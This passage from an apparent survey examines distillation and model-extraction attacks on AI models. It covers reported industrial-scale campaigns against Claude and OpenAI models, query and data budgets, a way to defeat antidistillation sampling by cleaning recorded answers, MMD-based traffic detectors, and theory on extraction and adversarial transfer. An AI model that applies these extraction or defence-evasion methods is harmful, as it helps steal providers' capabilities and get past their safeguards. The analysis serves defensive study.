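| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use and coordination of tools |

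In the grading tasks, an attacker can have Claude score the substitute's own attempts and then train the substitute by reinforcement learning to earn higher scores, rather than train it to copy Claude's solutions.

Anthropic described the volume, structure and focus of the prompts as "distinct from normal usage patterns". A single prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, might look harmless, but the campaigns stood out because they sent variations on such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, based partly on account records and evidence from other companies, but it did not publish the records.

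The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it had made development faster and cheaper.

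The agencies also said that Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3 and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026). They said that Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning, as Help Net Security reported in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying that it leaves out the value of distilled data.

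OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, which it defines as a model's internal record of working through a task, not normally shown to users. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and attributed a core group of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI also gave no success rate and described the requests as attempts that had not necessarily worked.

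In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported in October what it called early evidence that new safeguards had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The safeguards focus on Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic considers the most valuable data for distillers. Its classifier for blocking extraction attempts has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

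The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, which conflicts directly with what the agencies said two months later. DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier form of the charge. They told reviewers that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the web text used for its base model would have included some AI-generated writing, *Nature* reported in September 2025. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's October statement. MiniMax, Alibaba and StepFun do not seem to have replied in substance.

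The accusers compete with the Chinese companies they accuse or represent a rival government, and Anthropic argues in the same February post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The practice is not confined to Chinese companies. Engadget reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at xAI.

### How much the substitutes gained

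None of these disclosures measures how much the accused companies' models improved. Measuring that would require training the same starting model with and without the target's answers, as DeepSeek and the *s1* researchers did in their own experiments. Outsiders see only the finished models, which also reflect each company's pretraining, reinforcement learning and engineering.

Anthropic says that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. A US assessment centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weights model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The rating does not show how much of that ability came from distillation.

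The amount of distilled data alone does not show how much a model gained from it. DeepSeek reported pretraining its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, far too few to supply most of a model's general knowledge. But they would be a very large set of worked solutions, and *s1* produced a clear improvement with only a thousand solutions.

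For the same reason, collecting 90% less data does not necessarily reduce the attacker's benefit by 90%. If the remaining 10% covers the most useful prompts, the attacker may lose little. Anthropic's figure measures how well its safeguards limit data collection, which is probably all a provider can observe.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting AI models further. The published experiments suggest that distillation can improve a narrow skill a lot when the starting model is strong. It is unknown whether distillation explains most of any particular company's progress.

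### Query budget and data budget

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose describing an attacker by a query budget Q, a data budget D (here, the number of distinct prompts) and an interface profile P. The profile covers what the attacker can send and what comes back, such as text alone or text with probabilities. They say that earlier work on extracting language models gives only a query budget and assumes the attacker sends each prompt once.

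The two budgets matter separately because extra queries and extra prompts do different things. Suppose an attacker has 5,000 mathematics problems with known answers, and the target solves each of them 70% of the time. One query per problem gives about 3,500 correct solutions. Four independent attempts at each problem would give at least one correct solution for

$$1-0.3^4 = 99.2\%$$

of them, or about 4,960 problems. After that, further queries add almost nothing new, and the attacker needs more problems. Real attempts are not independent, and a target tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the figure is optimistic. If Q is smaller than D, the attacker has the opposite difficulty and must decide which prompts deserve a query.

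Libon and colleagues applied their framework to antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the target's choice of tokens so that its answers are worse training data. Its designers had tested it with one query for each of 5,231 school mathematics problems. In the settings that Libon and colleagues studied, the defence lowered the substitute's accuracy by about 40% and the target's by about 20%. They kept the same budgets but let the attacker clean up the recorded answers before training, which requires no queries. This alone raised the substitute's accuracy well above the level originally reported. A claim that a defence works therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do.

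Good prompts are scarce because they must meet several conditions. The target must be able to do the task and the substitute must not yet do it reliably, or the substitute has nothing to learn. The attacker also needs a way to recognise a bad answer. A known result is enough for a mathematics problem, but a task for a coding agent may need a whole software project with tests. Libon and colleagues note that writing such prompts at scale is costly, so an attacker cannot easily obtain more.

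The data budget depends partly on the query budget, because an attacker can query a language model for more prompts. Gudibande and colleagues obtained 6,000 questions from ChatGPT with a seed set of ten, much as the 2016 attack grew a training set from a few seed images. Anthropic says that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, not answers to copy. Prompts and tasks generated this way may be repetitive or too easy.

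Companies with their own chatbots can also use their customers' requests as prompts. These match real use more closely than invented prompts do. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. That alone would not prove that Moonshot trained on the answers.

### Comparing windows of traffic

A provider has to examine many prompts together if each one looks ordinary and only the overall pattern reveals an attack. Liu and colleagues' detector, which caught the random-word queries against text classifiers, compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with ordinary past traffic. A public language encoder first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists.

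The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of points are. It uses a similarity score k(a, b) that is 1 for identical queries and approaches 0 for very different ones. With k̄ for an average over pairs of queries,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k_{\text{ordinary}}+\bar k_{\text{incoming}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{across}}.$$

The first two averages compare queries within each set, and the last compares queries from one set with queries from the other. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal, say 0.30, and the result is near zero. If the incoming queries are instead unusually alike, averaging 0.50, and less like ordinary traffic, averaging 0.25 across the sets, the result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

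Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold without using any examples of attacks. They compared ordinary batches with each other and took the value that 95% of the comparisons fell below. The table shows how often the detector flagged a window, averaged over 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. For comparison, it includes a method based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of ordinary traffic.

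| Attack queries in the window | Flagged by MMD | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% (75 queries) | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% (150 queries) | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis method caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD did, but it also flagged one in seven ordinary windows. On a service with 1.5 million ordinary queries a day, or 1,000 windows, MMD would raise about three false alarms a day and the Mahalanobis method would raise 142. MMD's false-alarm rate is well below the 5% that the threshold might suggest, probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 reference batches, while the threshold comes from single comparisons.

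The fall in detection at low shares follows from the mathematics. If a share ρ of a window comes from an attack and the rest is ordinary, then apart from sampling noise

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\rho)=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(1).$$

At 10% the signal is 1/100 of its full strength, and at 5% it is 1/400, which is harder to separate from the variation between ordinary windows.

The other factor, MMD²(1), depends on how different the attack queries are from ordinary use. Queries built from fixed templates, or limited to one area of medicine, were easier to detect. Queries derived from Wikipedia text were harder to detect when they made up a small share of the queries, because they were close in meaning to the ordinary inputs for those tasks. As the two distributions approach each other, MMD²(1) falls to zero, and no threshold can separate them. Atli and colleagues had found the same limit with image filters.

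These tests were probably easier than monitoring a commercial assistant. In most pairings, the ordinary traffic came from a single task, such as film reviews or news articles, so almost any other text would stand out. A general assistant receives requests on every subject, and their mix changes over time. However, the campaigns that Anthropic described were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few skills, which should produce a strong signal in any window where they make up a large share of the traffic. Liu and colleagues did not test the detector on such traffic.

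## What theory explains about matching data

Liu and colleagues' detector works best when an attacker's queries look least like ordinary traffic. The attacker's theoretical guarantees are also weakest for such queries, because a copy that agrees with the target on unusual inputs may still disagree with it on ordinary ones. For extraction, a short calculation shows how large this disagreement can be. For transfer attacks, the theory concerns the models' gradients and is less directly connected to data.

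### A worst-case bound for extraction

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the task, meaning the inputs on which someone will use or test the copy. Let Q(x) be its probability among the attacker's queries. Suppose P(x) is never more than C times Q(x). The disagreement on the task, D_P, is the total probability of the inputs on which the copy f̂ and the target f differ, so

$$D_P=\sum_{x:\,\hat f(x)\neq f(x)}P(x)\;\le\;\sum_{x:\,\hat f(x)\neq f(x)}C\,Q(x)=C\,D_Q,$$

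where D_Q is the disagreement on new queries from the same source.

For example, suppose night-time photographs make up 20% of a traffic-sign classifier's inputs but only 1% of an attacker's queries. If the two sources differ in no other way, C is 20. A copy that disagrees with the target on every night-time photograph and on nothing else disagrees on 1% of the queries and 20% of the classifier's inputs. An attacker who checked the copy on spare queries would measure 99% fidelity, but its fidelity in use would be 80%.

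C also affects how many queries the attacker needs. Of 5,000 queries from the mismatched source, only 50 show signs at night, whereas 5,000 queries drawn from the task would include 1,000. To get 1,000 from the mismatched source, the attacker would need 100,000 queries.

Even a modest share of in-distribution data limits how far disagreement on the task can exceed disagreement on the queries. If a share s of the queries comes from the task's distribution, Q(x) is at least s·P(x), so C is at most 1/s whatever the other queries are. With one query in ten from the task's distribution, disagreement on the task is at most ten times the disagreement on the queries. The bound requires the attacker to keep using new in-distribution images throughout the attack rather than resending the same few.

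If the queries miss part of the task entirely, no finite C exists. The attacker can then separate the missed region R from the rest:

$$D_P\le P(R)+C\,D_Q,$$

where C now applies only outside R. If the queries miss 5% of the task, C is 2 elsewhere and disagreement on the queries is 1%, then disagreement on the task is at most 7%. The first term does not shrink with more queries.

In *BODAME*, Mori, Nitanda and Takeda (2021) proved results for two extremes of a defence in which the provider answers queries with an altered model. The altered model must stay within an average error ε of the true model on the task. At one extreme, the queries and the task cover the same inputs. If the attacker can also use the same class of models as the provider, the copy ends up within ε of the true model too, and the defence fails. This result assumes that the attacker matches the altered model perfectly on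 the queries, so D_Q is zero and the size of C makes no difference.

Mori and colleagues prove that, for models that predict one number from another, the provider can make the copy's error as large as it likes if the queries and the task do not overlap. Suppose task inputs lie between 0 and 1, the queries lie between 2 and 3, and the copy's output can change by at most 1 per unit of input. If the provider answers every query with 1,000, the copy's output on the task is at least 998, whatever the true values are. Shafran and colleagues relied on the same weakness when they altered a network to give misleading answers to out-of-distribution queries. Both results should be applied to ordinary targets with caution, because those targets do not give deliberately false answers.

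### Distances that depend on the models

The bound with C assumes nothing about the models, which makes it nearly useless for comparing collections of photographs. Two collections could have no exact image in common just because their images were compressed differently.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, developed a less strict comparison. They studied domain adaptation, in which a classifier learns from one distribution and works on another, as when a spam filter trained on some people's email has to serve a new user. Their measure considers only sets of inputs on which two models from a given class H could disagree. If the target and the copy both belong to H, then

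$$|D_P-D_Q|\;\le\;\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_P[h\neq h']-\Pr_Q[h\neq h']\Big|=\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q).$$

The middle expression is the largest gap between the two distributions in how often any two models from H disagree.

Suppose each model in H sorts numbers into "low" and "high" at some threshold. Two such models disagree only on the numbers between their thresholds. Suppose also that the task uses the 500 values 0.000, 0.002, ..., 0.998, and the queries use the 500 values 0.001, 0.003, ..., 0.999. The two sets share no values, so C is infinite. But the number of task values in any interval differs from the number of query values by at most one, so the two models' disagreement rates on the task and on the queries differ by at most 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points.

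The full theorem's bound on a classifier's error on the new distribution includes a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single model in H achieves on both distributions. In extraction, the target both labels the queries and defines the correct answers for the task, so λ is zero if H contains the target. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker's labels may follow different rules from the target's, as when antivirus products sort malware into families differently, and then no single model can match both sets of labels.

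Ben-David and colleagues also studied learners that combine a little data from the new distribution with a lot from the old one. The best weighting of the two sources depends on the amount of data from each and the distance between the distributions. On a sentiment-classification task, intermediate weights did better than using only one source or weighting every example equally. An attacker who has a few in-distribution examples must also choose how much weight to give them relative to the rest of the data.

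But this measure is also usually too pessimistic for large networks. Atli and colleagues' filter distinguished traffic signs from ImageNet photographs with 99% accuracy. If H is flexible enough to include that filter, the bound allows disagreement to be 98 percentage points higher on the task than on the queries. Yet their ImageNet copy was 94.8% accurate on traffic signs and the target was 98.1% accurate, so the two disagreed on at most 7.1% of the test images.

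### The theorems behind MISLEADER

Cheng and colleagues prove two bounds for MISLEADER, their defence that gives all users the same hard-to-copy answers. The first assumes that the attacker's queries follow the task's distribution exactly and that the loss never exceeds some limit B. It bounds the difference between the defence's training objective on n sampled images and its value over the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

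$$2B\,\mathfrak R_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

ℜₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models could fit random labels on n images. With B = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is only about 0.005. The first term can be much larger for flexible networks, and Cheng and colleagues do not calculate it. The theorem assumes there is no data mismatch, so it covers only the error from having a finite sample.

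The second theorem deals with mismatch in data-free attacks. It uses the Wasserstein distance W₁, the smallest average distance by which one distribution's inputs would have to move to produce the other distribution. Pair each task image x with a synthetic image x̃ in the way that gives this smallest average. If neither model's output can change faster than L times the change in the image, and the loss cannot change faster than ρ times the change in the outputs, then the loss on x and the loss on x̃ differ by at most 2ρL‖x − x̃‖. Averaging over all the pairs gives

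$$\big|\text{loss on the task}-\text{loss on the synthetic queries}\big|\le 2\rho L\,W_1.$$

Adversarial examples show why this bound is loose for image classifiers. Suppose changing an image by a distance of 0.5 changes the classifier's probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%. The probabilities change by 1.6 in total, so L is at least 1.6/0.5 = 3.2. If synthetic images lie an average distance of 10 from real ones and ρ is 1, the bound is at least 64, but two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total.

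Cheng and colleagues suggest that their ensemble may push the attacker's synthetic images further from real ones, which would increase W₁ and make extraction harder. The theorem does not establish this, because a larger W₁ only raises the upper bound on the copy's error, and the actual error may still be small.

### Why copies do better than the bounds

These bounds cover the worst case, a copy that matches the target on the queries but behaves differently elsewhere. Training rarely produces such a copy, because the target and the substitute usually have similar building blocks and often share pretrained features. A rule that explains the target's answers on one set of images therefore tends to carry over to others. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which shared initial weights let a copy learn to recognize digits from the target's outputs on noise images.

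Research on distillation covers the cooperative case, where nobody is trying to hide the target model (the "teacher"). In *Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images*, Kulkarni, Patil and Karande (2017) trained student models to imitate a digit classifier using photographs from CIFAR and another collection, and found this surprisingly efficient. The complexity of the images was a key factor, which fits the evidence from extraction attacks that varied queries work better than narrow ones.

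Agreement can also extend beyond the training distribution. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports an experiment in which a ResNet-18 student learned from a VGG-19 teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On versions of the photographs reduced to edges, an independently trained student agreed with the teacher 12% of the time, while some distillation methods raised agreement to 30% or more. The distilled students still disagreed with the teacher on most of these images. *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021) addresses the opposite concern, that ordinary distillation may fail when the training images are very different from the teacher's own domain. Its method cuts up unrelated images and reassembles the pieces into images closer to that domain.

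In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) treat distillation as matching the student's function to the teacher's, not as learning correct labels. In their best method, the teacher and the student both see the same randomly cropped images, blended in pairs. A half-and-half blend of a rose and a tulip has no correct label, but the student can still learn from the teacher's output on it, because that output is a value of the function the student has to match.

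This worked well even with few original images. On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, a ResNet-50 student eventually matched a far larger teacher. It clearly outperformed the same network trained from scratch on the true labels, and it also overtook a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large general collection. When images are scarce, a target's answers to altered versions of them can therefore train a better student than the original labels, so Shafran and colleagues' finding that true labels work about as well as a target's answers does not hold in every case.

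An attacker, however, would have to query the teacher for every new crop and blend, so 10,000 passes through 1,020 photographs would take about 10 million queries. When Beyer and colleagues instead recorded the teacher's answers once and reused them, the student overfitted, matching the recorded answers more closely but doing worse on new images.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often disagreed noticeably with their teachers, even with full access to them and enough capacity to match them perfectly. They attribute much of this gap to the difficulty of optimisation. Better-matched queries cannot remove that part of the error. This is consistent with Jagielski and colleagues' finding that a copy trained on the target's own images still fell short of perfect fidelity.

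Exact predictions are possible for much simpler models. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) derives the error of a student in linear regression from the sample sizes and data distributions of both student and teacher. It shows that, with the same number of examples, a suitable imperfect teacher can produce a better student than true labels can. This may help explain why some extracted copies become more accurate than their targets, but the analysis assumes linear relationships and normally distributed inputs.

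### Choosing queries instead of sampling them

The bounds apply to queries drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can design each query after seeing the earlier answers. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that this is a form of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In the version they call query synthesis, the learner can invent any input and needs no knowledge of the data distribution.

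A simple example is a classifier that labels numbers below a threshold negative and the rest positive. If the threshold lies between 0 and 1, finding it to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn examples. Binary search needs ten queries, because each answer halves the interval that could contain the threshold and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Most of these queries lie close to the threshold and cover almost none of the task's inputs. The copy is still accurate everywhere, because the attacker knows that there is only one threshold to find.

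The same idea works for linear classifiers with many inputs. On 64-pixel images of digits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered a two-class linear model with 900 hard-label queries, at an estimated cost of $0.09. The recovered weights, scaled to length 1, were within 0.0001 of the target's. The number of queries the algorithm needs is roughly proportional to d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of inputs and ε is the permitted error in the weights.

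They also attacked kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries. The attack started with random points, then repeatedly queried the point where the current copy's prediction was least certain. On one census dataset, 48 queries gave a copy with 98.2% accuracy, while an earlier method needed 10,901 queries to reach 97.0%. On three other datasets, the new method also used far fewer queries but was about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate.

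These savings depend on knowing the type of model and working out which versions of it remain possible after each answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say this is very complicated for deep networks, and that the methods they cite for such networks use some of the training data or similar samples. For some types of model, active learning needs about as many labels as random sampling. Chandrasekaran and colleagues caution that a small error in a linear model's weights does not always mean a small error on real data.

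Shafran and colleagues doubt that clever querying explains the low query counts in extraction papers on neural networks, because active-learning researchers face nearly the same problem and report less impressive results.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

A transfer attack needs only the right direction in which to change an input, so a bound on disagreement says little about it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give an account based on gradients. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at some input and ĝ the gradient of the substitute's loss. An attacker who may change the input by a distance ε moves it in the direction of ĝ. If the change is small, the target's loss rises by about

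$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The rise therefore depends on how sensitive the target is, measured by the length of g, and on how well the gradients align. The length of the substitute's gradient cancels out.

The table gives a worked example for an input with two features and ε = 0.1. The two targets' gradients point in the same direction, but one is five times as long as the other.

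| Substitute's gradient | Cosine of the angle | Rise in loss, target gradient (3, 4) | Rise in loss, target gradient (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.096 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A poorly aligned substitute does more damage to the sensitive target than a perfectly aligned one does to the other target. This is one reason transfer rates against different targets do not directly show whose data matched better.

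A third factor is how much the substitute's loss varies when the attacker trains it on different samples from the same distribution. Suppose four such substitutes have losses of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 on the same altered image. The variance is 0.005, so the loss hardly depends on the sample. If the losses are 0.5, 1.0, 3.0 and 3.5, the average is the same but the variance is 1.625. An attack on one of these substitutes may rely on something it learned by chance from its training sample and that the target did not learn.

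Demontis and colleagues tested this account on handwritten eights and nines. They trained the target and the substitute on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker did not query the target. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Attacks tended to transfer better when the substitute's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's, and attacks built on simpler substitutes generally transferred better. Substitutes trained on 1,180 images, 20% of their data, did about as well as those trained on all 5,900. Tests on Android malware supported the main findings.

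All of these substitutes used data from the target's own distribution. The experiments therefore explain how a small sample from that distribution can be enough, but they don't measure how much alignment an attacker loses by using data from another source.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to that question. They adapt an earlier theorem that gives a lower bound on the chance of transfer, based on the models' error rates, the smoothness of their loss and the similarity of their gradients. One of the terms subtracted from the bound is proportional to

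$$\sqrt{2-2s},$$

where s is the lowest cosine similarity between the two gradients over the data distribution. The square root is 0 when the gradients always point the same way, 1 when s is 0.5 and about 1.4 when s is 0. One badly aligned input is enough to weaken the guarantee for all of them.

They also propose that a shift in the training data makes the substitute's gradients less similar to the target's. To test this, they trained the targets normally and trained substitutes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette data altered with Mixup, CutMix, Cutout or label smoothing. All four methods reduced gradient similarity, generally by more when the alteration was stronger, and transfer got worse. This supports a link between mismatched data and weaker transfer. However, the methods also changed the models' smoothness, and, as in the tests with altered targets, every model learned from the same underlying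 photographs.

### Fragile features that models share

The gradient account does not explain why separately trained models have similar gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the similarity to the data. They argue that images contain patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People barely notice these patterns, but networks trained for accuracy tend to use them. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses them fools both.

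In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images nevertheless classified unaltered test images far better than chance. The small changes must therefore have contained information that helps a network recognise real cats.

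They then connected this to transfer by training several architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images also tended to be fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

If this explanation is right, the attacker needs only data in which the same fragile patterns predict the same classes, not the target's own images. New web photographs of the same subjects would often meet that condition, but data from a different sensor or hospital might not, even if a person would consider the subject identical.

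Nakkiran's (2019) response, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the explanation does not cover every adversarial example. He made small changes to images that fooled one network but hardly transferred to others trained on the same task. When he relabelled these images and trained a new network on them, it learned almost nothing useful about the real classes. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit faults specific to one network. The account of transfer still largely holds, because the examples without useful features hardly transferred.

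### From dataset distance to transfer

None of these accounts predicts a transfer rate from a measured distance between two datasets. The extraction bounds use such distances, but they only limit how often two models disagree on ordinary inputs, which doesn't determine whether attacks transfer between them. Two models can agree on every ordinary image and still have gradients that point in different directions, or they can disagree often and still share enough fragile features for an attack to work.

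Predicting the transfer rate from the distance between datasets would require two rules, one relating distance to gradient similarity and another relating gradient similarity to the transfer rate. Zhang and colleagues' bound partly supplies the second rule, but they offer only a hypothesis and experiments with altered images for the first. The irregular results of the overlap experiments suggest a single measure of distance may not be enough. An attacker would also struggle to apply these rules, because measuring the distance requires samples of the target's data and measuring the similarity requires the target's gradients.
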